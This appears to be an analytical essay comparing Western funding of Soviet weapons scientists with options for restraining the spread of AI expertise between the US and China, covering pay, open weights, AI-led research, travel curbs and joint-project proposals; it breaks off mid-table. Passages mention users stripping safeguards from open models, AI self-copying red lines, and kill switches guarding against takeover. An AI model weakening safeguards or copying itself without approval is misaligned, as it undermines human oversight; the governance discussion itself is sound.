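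Schweitzer (2012), in *The life and legacy of Moscow's science center*, thought the decisive factor was probably that no one in the Russian government would take responsibility for the center. The atomic ministry had been its patron, but by 2007 the ministry had become Rosatom, a state corporation busy selling reactors abroad, and the center distracted it from more profitable work. Bergstrom thought the Russian Academy of Sciences was the natural new patron, but it lacked political influence and access to secret sites.

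Russian scientists wanted to keep the ISTC, which had won over many of the people it paid. In an interview with the government's own newspaper, Yevgeny Avrorin, a former scientific director of the weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, urged the government not to abandon the center. The government withdrew anyway. The hope of the 1990s had depended on scientists having influence in Moscow, but by 2010 veterans of the security services had far more.

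### The end of Nunn–Lugar and laboratory cooperation

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the Nunn–Lugar agreement when it expired the following year. It offered instead an equal partnership in which Russia and the United States would use their experience to help other countries with nuclear security. The narrower agreement of 2013 left Russia to pay for destroying its own missiles and chemical weapons, but still allowed the US Energy Department to work with Rosatom on guarding nuclear material.

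That arrangement lasted about 18 months. After Russia annexed Crimea, the Defense Department's biological work, which had begun in 1996, also ended, according to DTRA's *Russian Federation FactSheet* (2022). The Energy Department cancelled visits in which American and Russian scientists were to discuss nuclear security and atomic safety. In December 2014, at a meeting in a Moscow hotel, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom would accept no more help securing its nuclear sites. Rosatom blamed the cancelled visits and said it would resume work "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit and respect", as quoted in Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015).

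At the same time, Congress denied the Energy Department's entire request of $92.3 million for threat reduction in Russia in fiscal year 2015. Even if Rosatom had agreed, the Americans would have had only unspent money from earlier years.

Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, worried about upkeep, such as repairing the fences and keeping the video cameras working. Americans could no longer visit to check on this work, and losing that access probably did more harm than losing any single project.

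### CERN breaks with Russian institutes

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western institutions broke off cooperation. American companies left Russia, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in effect did the same. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on March 8, two weeks after the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

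CERN's cooperation agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In June 2022 CERN's council said it intended to let the Russian agreement lapse, and it confirmed this in December 2023 (CERN, 2023). The agreement ended on November 30, 2024, so Russian institutes had more than two years' warning. By then, fewer than 350 scientists at CERN were still affiliated with them, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

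The break applied only to institutes, so a Russian physicist employed by a university in another country could continue to take part. This was humane, but it also rewarded leaving Russia, which would have conflicted with the purpose of a program meant to keep weapons experts at home.

CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international organization near Moscow. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative on the CERN council, had represented his country at Dubna for more than twenty years. He warned that the tie gave Russian spies "a backdoor" to the latest science, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). CERN replied that it was a peaceful and transparent organization. Russia also still takes part in the space station and in ITER, the international fusion project in France, the latter reported by Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

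### Treason cases against scientists

The Russian state has also made foreign contacts dangerous for its scientists. Several of the best-known cases involve the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, which studies hypersonic flight, and TsNIIMash, a rocket research institute under Roscosmos. The sources for these cases are Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026), The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) and Space War's *Russia jails space engineer for 7 years for treason* (2016).

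| Scientist | Employer | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Lapygin | TsNIIMash | Sentenced to 7 years, September 2016 |
| Anatoly Maslov | Novosibirsk institute | Sentenced to 14 years, May 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | Novosibirsk institute (former director) | Sentenced to 15 years, September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev | Novosibirsk institute | Sentenced to 12.5 years, May 2026; under house arrest during his appeal |
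| Vladislav Galkin | Tomsk Polytechnic University | Same sentence and appeal; the court ordered a medical examination in October 2026 |
| Maxim Kravchuk | TsNIIMash | Arrested in June 2026 and held for trial |

Kravchuk, 35, is at least the fourth TsNIIMash scientist to face treason charges since 2019. Russian law keeps such cases secret, so outsiders rarely learn what the accused allegedly did. Kommersant reports that the case against Zvegintsev and Galkin may have started with an article on gas dynamics they published in an Iranian journal. Both deny the charges.

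If that is right, Russia is punishing contact with one of the countries Western governments had most wanted its scientists to avoid. Fear of prison may well keep experts away from foreign clients more effectively than a part-time grant. But it also discourages ordinary publication, and it doesn't stop sales that the state approves. In 2023 colleagues at the Novosibirsk institute wrote an open letter asking for help to save Russian aerodynamics from "impending collapse".

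None of these reports links the charges to ISTC grants. But a scientist who once described his weapons experience in a proposal to foreign governments now has good reason to wonder who can read the proposal.

### Did Western money preserve a war industry?

Critics charge that Western money kept weapons institutes and rocket factories running until Russia could afford to use them again. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, made this criticism of the ISTC in 2011. He told The Moscow Times that whatever good the center had done, "it probably undid by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". Ryan answered, three years before Russia annexed Crimea, that Russia's military industry was no great worry because "we're not on the verge of war".

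To prove the charge, someone would have to show that Western money reached a particular team, that the team would have broken up without it, and that its members, or people they trained, later worked on weapons used in Ukraine. The evidence for each is patchy, and nobody seems to have shown all three for a single team.

Jamestown Foundation's *Western Funding Supported Russian Scientists Connected to the Military-Industrial Complex* is strongest on the links between Russian universities and weapons makers. It connects a Kazan technical university with a maker of military radar and a plant producing Iranian-designed attack drones, and St. Petersburg Polytechnic University with the developer of the Orlan-10 drone. But it traces almost no money, and much of its evidence of Western support consists of scientists publishing in foreign journals or using foreign equipment, which is very different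 from paying to keep an institute open.

IPP helped institutes recruit younger scientists, which is better evidence that the money held teams together. About 15 percent of the program's Russian participants were born in 1970 or later, according to Bellona, an environmental group. They were at most 52 when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so many were probably still working. It is unknown whether they were working on weapons, because nobody tracked their careers.

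Western money most clearly preserved useful Russian skills through commercial deals. An American engine order saved Energomash from closure, and contracts from Sun Microsystems kept together the Elbrus designers whose processors the Russian Defense Ministry later bought. These cases don't establish that those skills went into weapons fired at Ukraine.

The ISTC's spending was small beside what Russia later spent on its military. In 2011 Russia was starting a $700 billion program to modernize its forces by 2020, or about $70 billion a year. The ISTC had spent roughly $1 billion in Russia since 1994, enough to fund that program for about five days. This comparison is a little unfair to the critics, who are mostly concerned with the 1990s. The state was barely paying then, and ISTC money made up as much as half the budget at some institutes, so even a small sum could have kept a team together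 through the decade.

Defenders reply that if the institutes had collapsed, more expertise would have reached Iran and North Korea. Schweitzer recalls that before the ISTC opened, some of the Urals rocket engineers who had been stopped on their way to North Korea came to his office looking for projects. He also describes an unnamed man, evidently Vyacheslav Danilenko, who applied for an ISTC grant in the mid-1990s. Reviewers approved the proposal, but none of the donors considered it important enough to fund.

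These stories show that some people who looked for dangerous foreign work also looked for legitimate work, but not how many would have gone abroad if the institutes had failed. Schweitzer's Russian colleagues told him that the center mattered most to talented scientists who were about to leave research for business. Some of that business involved selling dual-use technology abroad, but much of it was presumably harmless.

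The critics and the defenders therefore both assume that the teams would have broken up without Western money. If the teams would have stayed together anyway, the money neither preserved Russia's weapons industry nor prevented much expertise from spreading. Otherwise, it did some of both, and the balance depends on how many people would have gone to work for Iran and how many would have taken civilian jobs in Russia, such as in banking.

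The West was probably right to start paying, but it probably continued for too long. The defenders have the better case for the mid-1990s, when wages were months late and foreign recruiters were active. Their case is much weaker after about 2002, when nuclear workers' pay had recovered and IPP was helping institutes hire people too young to have built Soviet weapons.

### What an exit plan needs

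Three weeks after Medvedev's decree, Senator Lugar wrote to the secretary of state to ask whether the administration had a Plan B. A program should have a backup plan before it makes its first payment, and the plan should also cover the funder leaving. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from the ISTC's sister center in Ukraine, a friendly country. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026), the center was one of 66 organizations that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "anti-American, useless, or wasteful".

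Fixed terms with a long notice period would help in either case. CERN's institutes knew what to expect, whereas the ISTC's scientists spent nine months not knowing whether their projects would continue. Funders could also set aside the full cost of each project when they approve it, so that a change of government does not interrupt pay midway.

The partner's own government has to take over whatever is worth keeping. The ISTC took more than a decade to adopt its first plans for making selected institutes self-supporting. It would have been better for Russia to pay a small share of the costs from the beginning, with its share and its control over the program increasing together every year. Russia would then have gained equal status gradually, before resentment made it a condition for continuing.

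The program also needs one official in charge on the partner's side. Dvorkin reports that in Ukraine a single deputy defense minister oversaw the dismantling of the entire nuclear arsenal, and the work went almost flawlessly. In Russia several ministries shared each project, and an attempt to put one in charge failed because none wanted to lose its source of money.

Records are a harder problem. When the ISTC left Moscow, documents on its work in Russia went to two Russian archives, one for scientific and technical records and one for the atomic industry. ISTC proposals listed team members and their weapons experience. An archive of such documents would make it easy to identify people with foreign contacts. Funders should agree at the start on what the host government may keep, and hold a separate copy abroad for later evaluation.

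Deleting the names would be safest for the scientists, but evaluators need the names to find out what the scientists went on to do. One compromise is to replace each name with a code and keep the key in another country, with rules on who may use it and when to destroy it. This would protect survey answers and notes about foreign clients who approached the scientists. It would not hide who took part from the host government, which has to approve the proposals.

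Participants therefore need protection that does not depend on secrecy. Each scientist should have a copy of the government's written consent to the project, including permission for any foreign travel and publications. That could help in an honest court, but it would help much less if the security services can decide years later that the subject was secret. For people in serious danger, funders should arrange visas and jobs in a friendly country in advance. Western governments tried to stop weapons scientists from emigrating in the 1990s, but a scientist who moves to a university in Germany is a much smaller proliferation risk than one who has to find his own way out.

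## Checking whether the same conditions hold for AI researchers

Western money probably did the most good in Russia while weapons specialists were poor and had foreign offers. In late 2026, most of the conditions are missing for AI researchers, though a sharp fall in AI investment could bring some of them back.

Developers train a frontier AI model by feeding huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without help from the people who trained it. By contrast, India could not quickly build a rocket engine from drawings alone.

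Six conditions gave the post-Soviet programs a chance of working:

| Condition | Soviet weapons specialists, 1990s | AI researchers, late 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists are poor or idle | Yes | No | A slump in AI investment |
| Dangerous buyers are bidding | A few | No sign of it for people | More countries with large data centers |
| The knowledge sits mainly in people | Largely | Partly, and less each year | AI that chooses its own research goals |
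| The host government consents | Yes, until about 2010 | Only for some safety research | Progress in US–China talks |
| The payer has something the host needs | Yes, money and markets | Yes, chips, but Washington won't trade them | Chinese chips catching up |
| Leaks can be noticed | Rarely | For job moves, but not for copied files | Monitoring of computing power |

### Pay and job moves

Chinese AI researchers are employed and well paid. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, quotes a researcher who thinks an ordinary colleague would now accept no less than 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), twice last year's figure. A large company has perhaps 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan. Doctoral students on internships at ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba can make 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day, whereas the ISTC paid senior weapons scientists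 about $21 a day.

They also change jobs easily. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies in the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). ByteDance's main model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 specialists, about 30 of whom went to its rival Tencent. Chip companies are trying to keep their engineers by giving them shares. Stan's *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (2026) reports that Cambricon has given shares to 85 percent of its staff and AMEC to more than 97 percent.

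American companies also have strong reasons to keep their researchers. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) calculate that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Revenue is not profit, but companies growing this fast don't leave experienced researchers without work.

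A funder would therefore have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world. One recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort. ChinaTechNews puts the top pay packages at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), though 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people get more than 100 million yuan. Paying 20 million yuan to each of the 200 would cost about $556 million a year. The ISTC spent $785 million on more than 69,000 participants over almost 14 years. The AI researchers' employers could also raise their offers.

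### Who would want the knowledge

Officials in Washington and Beijing agree that nonstate actors, at least, should not have the most capable models. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would draw up best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) gives the example of a rogue group that adapts a language model to biochemistry and uses it to invent a new pathogen. Such a group wants a finished model and has little use for someone who knows how to pretrain one, because it could not afford the chips.

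A government is more likely to want the researchers themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Few other countries, then, have many people who have built one. A wealthy country with new data centers might save years by hiring a dozen experienced researchers.

Mizin's objection about missiles, that experts are of little use without the facilities, would also apply to AI in a poor or heavily sanctioned country. A single full experiment on a large model can use computing power worth tens of millions of yuan, according to 华尔街见闻. North Korea's hackers might well gain from an AI expert's advice on using existing models, but the country would struggle to find the chips to train a frontier model.

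The reported bidders are mostly Chinese companies, and the foreign buyers who worry Beijing are American. Meta agreed to buy the Chinese startup Manus for $2 billion, but the Chinese government forced it to undo the deal, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Neither the reported bidding nor the Manus deal resembles Rubtsov's visit to the Makeyev bureau on behalf of North Korea.

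It also removes the common interest that sustained the 1990s programs. Washington and Moscow could agree, at least officially, that Scud designers should not work in Pyongyang. With AI, the American and Chinese governments each mainly fear losing their experts to the other. Chinese officials would probably see an American offer to pay Chinese researchers as an attempt to obtain their knowledge.

### Training recipes and the people who know them

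The analogy is stronger when it comes to unpublished know-how. Chinese researchers call the know-how behind a model its "recipe", which includes how large to make the model, how to mix the data, what order to train on it in and which tricks matter. Much of it comes from failed experiments that nobody publishes. 华尔街见闻 compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where engineers could not fully capture their manufacturing methods in patents.

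Companies gain a lot from hiring the right person. Zhou Chang, who had led pretraining at Alibaba for models that handle both images and text, moved to ByteDance in late 2024. ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in the same field, which became the basis for its popular video model, Seedance. A researcher who helped build Zhipu's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot AI and is listed among the contributors to its K3 model. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews. ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important areas in case a competitor hires away an entire team.

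Recruiters earn their living by finding talent, so they have an interest in making it sound scarce. But ByteDance's list of researchers to approach in 2024 had only a few hundred names, which is close to the recruiter's 200. Both numbers include only people who could lead the work, as did Washington's estimate of 500 Soviet scientists. Schweitzer's objection to that estimate would apply here too, because a foreign laboratory may also need engineers who can keep thousands of chips running together.

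However, some valuable know-how can be written down. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs can help a competitor, they can spread through a spy or a careless e-mail without anyone changing jobs.

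### Models that anyone can download

A company that releases a model with open weights publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open, because Chinese companies want other businesses at home and abroad to build on them. Users can change such a model and weaken its safeguards without the developer knowing.

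A model's weights let a user do what the model can do, but they do not contain full instructions for building the next one. Open weights are therefore most useful to people who want to misuse an existing capability, such as help with a cyberattack, and less useful to a country that wants to build its own frontier models. Paying researchers addresses only the risk that they will help such a country. A researcher could accept a foreign stipend and refuse every suspicious client, yet still work for a company that releases its model's weights.

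Chinese models are also close to the best American ones. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford's 2026 index, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. The American lead is probably larger than this, because American companies hold some models back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public after the model found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that Chinese developers tended to match the best American systems some months later. If that continues, anyone may be able to download a model with a dangerous capability within months after that capability first appears in an American laboratory.

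The US government has little standing to object to open models, because it does not restrict them and the Trump administration encouraged American companies to make them in its AI plan of July 2025.

### Research done by AI systems

AI systems now do some of the work that a foreign laboratory would hire people to do. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent but ran none of the measured work entirely alone. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time.

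IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at its figure of 26 percent for the share of internal AI research and development led by Claude. The company took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI agents had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counts as "leading" when it does most of the task from general instructions and a person supervises. The figure was below 1 percent in February. Claude may be an unreliable judge of its own contribution, but such a large increase on the same scale is hard to explain by bias alone.

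Other evidence supports this. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents had at least doubled what each Anthropic researcher produced, although some colleagues at METR disagree. Claude has also improved at judging what to try next. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

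This weakens the case for paying people, because a buyer may need fewer of them. Suppose a foreign laboratory needs the output of 20 experienced researchers, and a Western program has persuaded 12 of the 20 it approached to stay at home. With only eight people, the laboratory is stuck. If AI agents multiply each person's output by two and a half, the eight can do the work of 20. The program has kept everyone it paid and has still failed. (The numbers are invented, but the multiplier is not far above Kwa's estimate.)

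For now, the same trend may make a few people more valuable, because someone who knows which experiments are worth running can direct thousands of agents. A laboratory without such a person may waste its chips on the wrong experiments. A foreign laboratory would also need models as good as Anthropic's to get the same benefit. In July 2026 the US government still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, though open models may catch up. If AI systems learn to set research goals as well as people do, the weights and the chips will matter far more than who works where. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

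### What the two governments allow

China is using travel restrictions to keep AI expertise from spreading abroad, as the West tried to do with Russian weapons expertise through grants. Top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before traveling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some have had to hand their passports to their employers. China already limited travel by its nuclear scientists, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials began telling some AI and chip executives in September that their spouses and children needed permission too.

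Rules that took effect on September 15 go further by letting the government bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warned that officials could define such offenses vaguely.

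These controls may keep more people in China than any foreign stipend could. At Arzamas-16, too, travel restrictions may have done more than the ISTC's grants to keep people from leaving. But Bloomberg suggested that China's controls could also push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

Many AI researchers do not want to leave anyway. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China, and Tencent has let some arrivals from Silicon Valley run whole teams. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI specialists from all countries to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

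The Chinese government is currently unlikely to consent to American payments. In April its planning agency and other bodies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. A center in China that needed official consent for each project, as the ISTC did, would have almost nothing to fund.

Safety research is the exception. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Leading scientists from both countries have also met five times to discuss technical dangers, and agreed in 2024 on "red lines" such as AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Private foundations paid for the Brookings talks, which helped them survive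 changes of government. Some of the Chinese institutes involved are close to the state, which makes official consent easier to get but makes it harder for American partners to know whose opinion they are hearing. The work involves few of the engineers who train the largest models.

### What Washington could offer

Chinese companies need chips more than American salaries. Brundage and Werner argue that China has more than enough skilled engineers to build very powerful AI systems and that its main shortage is computing power. American export controls have slowed China's progress, but they think the controls only delay when it will have very powerful AI.

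The United States has leverage, and Chinese institutions would also like access to its best AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the company's Mythos model. MacCarthy and Schonander think access could help Chinese institutions defend their computer systems, but they quote an analyst who calls granting it "politically radioactive". MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the two governments' talks on AI risk, and they oppose offering China more powerful chips in exchange for limits on its open models.

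Their caution is sensible. NASA paid Russians who already knew how to build rockets, whereas supplying advanced chips would directly improve what China can do, and Chinese companies might then publish the results. Beijing needs the chips, but Washington can't offer them without these risks. It also can't wait indefinitely, because the American advantage will shrink if China learns to make better chips itself.

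### Noticing a leak

Important AI researchers are much easier to find than Soviet atomic scientists were in 1992, when the CIA was still compiling a list of them. AI researchers' names appear on papers, technical reports and shared code, and Chinese recruiters use these to decide whom to call. When someone prominent joins a rival, the rival's next report may list them as a contributor.

Some transfers are as hard to detect as "moonlighting by modem" was in the 1990s. Outsiders can't tell what a candidate revealed in a job interview, and an engineer can advise a foreign client by video call without travelling. The transfer of model weights is even harder to detect, because copying them leaves the original in place.

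Tracking the use of computing power may give a better warning. Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States and China could verify promises about AI this way. A country training its first frontier model would need a great many chips, which are easier to notice than a germ-weapons laboratory in a converted feed plant. Adapting an open model takes far fewer chips, so tracking would catch a state's large training project but probably miss a terrorist group.

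### If the money runs out

The risk of a slump is the strongest reason to take the post-Soviet analogy seriously. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews said that fewer Chinese teams were still pretraining their own models, and that only about a dozen companies could afford to continue. If the 200 people who can lead this work were spread evenly among those companies and half of the companies stopped pretraining, 100 people would lose the work they knew best within a short time.

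Those people would have rare skills, and China's travel rules would make it hard to take those skills to California. Some might miss working at the frontier more than they missed the salary, as a minority of Russian weapons specialists did. A foreign government with a new data center could offer them frontier work again. Keeping all 100 in other research for two years, at 3 million yuan a year each, would cost about $83 million, plus the computing power to make the work interesting. A government could afford that, and it is less than a third of what IPP had spent by 2007.

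But even a slump would not recreate the conditions of Russia in 1992. Nuclear warhead designers had few civilian employers, while AI specialists leaving China's large companies are already founding startups and bringing AI into older industries. The Chinese state also has money and regards these people as strategic assets, so it could hire them. And the later a slump comes, the more of these specialists' work AI systems will be able to do.

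The danger would be greatest if a slump came soon, hit China's private laboratories harder than its state ones, and left other countries with plenty of chips. The warning signs would be laboratories closing whole pretraining teams, well-known researchers staying out of work for months, and foreign employers that had never trained a large model trying to recruit researchers. In late 2026, with companies paying interns $700 a day, the first two signs are hard to find.

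## Designing an offer to rival AI researchers

Chinese AI researchers have little need for a foreign stipend, but the American and Chinese governments agree that terrorists and criminals should not have the most capable models. The designers of a program based on that common interest would have to decide whom to include, what to offer, what restraint to ask for, how to check it, when to suspend the benefits and how to end the arrangement. Published proposals for US–China cooperation on AI cover some of these decisions, though most of the proposals concern rivalry between great powers and have little to do with third countries.

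### Individuals, laboratories or the state

A program for individuals could approach the few hundred people who might lead a foreign country's first pretraining effort. It could also reach specialists who have left the big companies, whom a deal with those companies would miss. But a Chinese researcher who privately accepted American money could get into serious trouble at home. Individuals also have no control over whether their employers publish model weights.

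The laboratory makes that decision. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford pretraining, so a funder could deal with all of them. A company can also guard its files and forbid its staff to advise outside clients, but its promise does not bind anyone else.

Only the Chinese government could bind every company at once and punish those that broke the rules. But an agreement with China's commerce ministry might have little effect on its military or intelligence services. Congress ran into the same problem when it withheld money from the Russian Space Agency, which had no authority over other ministries that were dealing with Iran.

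The laboratories are the best partners for preventing onward spread, provided the Chinese government consents in writing. They control the model weights and employ the people who know the training recipes.

### Salary, computing power, model access and status

Salary is the simplest thing to offer, and the most useful if AI investment collapses. Suppose a program employed 100 Chinese researchers full-time for a year. Ten of them could lead a pretraining effort and would cost 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) each, at the rates recruiters quote. The other 90 would be experienced colleagues at 2 million yuan ($280,000) each. Salaries would total 380 million yuan (about $53 million).

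The ISTC paid senior scientists about $21 a day, roughly five times the average Russian wage. The table shows the cost at that rate and at five times the average Chinese urban wage, assumed to be 120,000 yuan ($16,800) a year. The cost of computing power is based on an assumed rent of $3 an hour for an advanced AI chip running all year.

| What the program pays for | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 100 researchers at the ISTC's rate, for 220 days | $0.5 million |
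| 100 researchers at the ISTC's multiple of local wages | $8.8 million |
| 100 researchers at current Chinese market pay | $53 million |
| 1,000 chips | $26 million |
| 10,000 chips | $263 million |

At the ISTC's rate, the entire group would cost less than two ordinary researchers do now. Even the wage-adjusted stipend is only $88,000 a person, less than a third of what each of the 90 colleagues earns. A government could afford to match market pay, but more than half the money would go to ten people.

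The program could avoid a bidding war with employers by offering researchers computing power, which many of them are short of, instead of salaries. The researchers would stay on their employers' payrolls. A thousand chips would cost half as much as paying market-rate salaries and give each researcher ten chips, enough for serious experiments on existing models. The funder could run the machines itself, watch what the researchers did with them and cut off access within minutes. It would need to watch closely, because a team could also use 1,000 chips to train a fairly capable new model over several months.

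Chinese institutions also want access to American models, and that access is just as easy to withdraw. But a company can train its own model on a better model's answers and keep the gains after its access ends.

Giving Chinese scientists equal status would cost almost no money. They could help direct the program, choose projects and sign the results. Russian officials resented one-sided inspections, which is a reason to offer this from the start. Equal status alone won't persuade a company to hold back a profitable model, though it may make the other benefits easier to accept.

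### What to ask for and how to check it

A funder could ask researchers not to work for certain foreign clients and to report any approaches. Private advice is hard to detect, so the funder would mostly have to trust the researchers to comply.

Laboratories could also agree to protect their models' weights to a common standard, which outside inspectors could check. They could agree not to publish a model's weights until testers had found that it would not give much help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A breach would be obvious, because anyone could download the weights. But nobody could then get the copies back, so inspectors would have to see the test results before release.

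The two governments could promise to tell each other quickly about stolen weights or a dangerous model in the wrong hands, though neither could confirm that the other had reported everything.

### Suspension and exit

Each laboratory should lose benefits only for its own conduct, a protection the Russian Space Agency lacked under Section 6 of the Iran Nonproliferation Act. Computing power can be withdrawn in part, so penalties could also be milder than a complete cutoff. A laboratory that missed an inspection could lose a quarter of its chips until it let the inspectors in, and one that published a model without testing it could lose all of them.

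The arrangement also needs a fixed term, a long notice period and rules on what each side keeps. Those rules matter more for AI than they did for the space station, because either partner in an AI project can copy the software and leave, while neither country could take its modules and run a station alone. A joint project should therefore produce only what each side would be content to let the other keep.

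### A joint US–China laboratory

The proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) fails this test. It would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI spending to OpenSeek so that it could offer the highest pay and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country that can run only a few copies gains little from having the best model.

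The joint laboratory is meant to end the race for military dominance. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think that a country losing that race might attack before it was too late. They rule out disarmament because giving up advanced AI would mean giving up its medical and economic benefits. They prefer sharing, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But either government could share a decent model while secretly building a better one, so they propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. Both countries would then know they are at the frontier.

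Merging projects into OpenSeek doesn't solve the problem of trust, because a government could still run a smaller secret laboratory that used everything OpenSeek learned and added its own discoveries. To rule that out, each country would have to check how the other was using its chips. If they could do that reliably, they could agree to slow the race without merging anything.

The plan might also increase the spread of expertise to third parties. OpenSeek would combine the best American and Chinese recipes and teach them to a larger group of people, any of whom could later take a job elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries as a benefit of the merger, but they do not discuss leaks to anyone else. They also do not explain what would suspend the arrangement or how it would end.

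### Forethought's international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a club of states instead. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought modeled the club on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

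The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

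Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that Washington would refuse to include it, but it would encourage China to join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, to make it easier for China to join. A country that stayed outside could still be "in good standing" if it stopped training frontier models. In return it would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

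The equity seems too small a reward to persuade China to give up frontier training. Forethought reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If every country in the world qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent. Even if it also bought all of the 23 percent set aside for later investors, it would have less than a quarter of the votes and could not block a major decision by itself.

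The main aims are to slow development at dangerous moments and to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted weights among the founding countries and giving each country's leaders a kill switch for the data centers, mostly to protect against an American takeover.

Good standing is nevertheless the closest these proposals come to paying for restraint, and it would suit other countries better than it would suit China. A rich state that would have to hire foreign experts to build its first frontier model might prefer cheap access to another country's model. If enough such states accepted, fewer would be trying to hire those experts.

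### Joint research on safety

A much smaller kind of cooperation appears in Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They look for research that rivals could share without advancing dangerous AI in general, helping the other side catch up, exposing secrets or creating chances for sabotage. They compare four areas:

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
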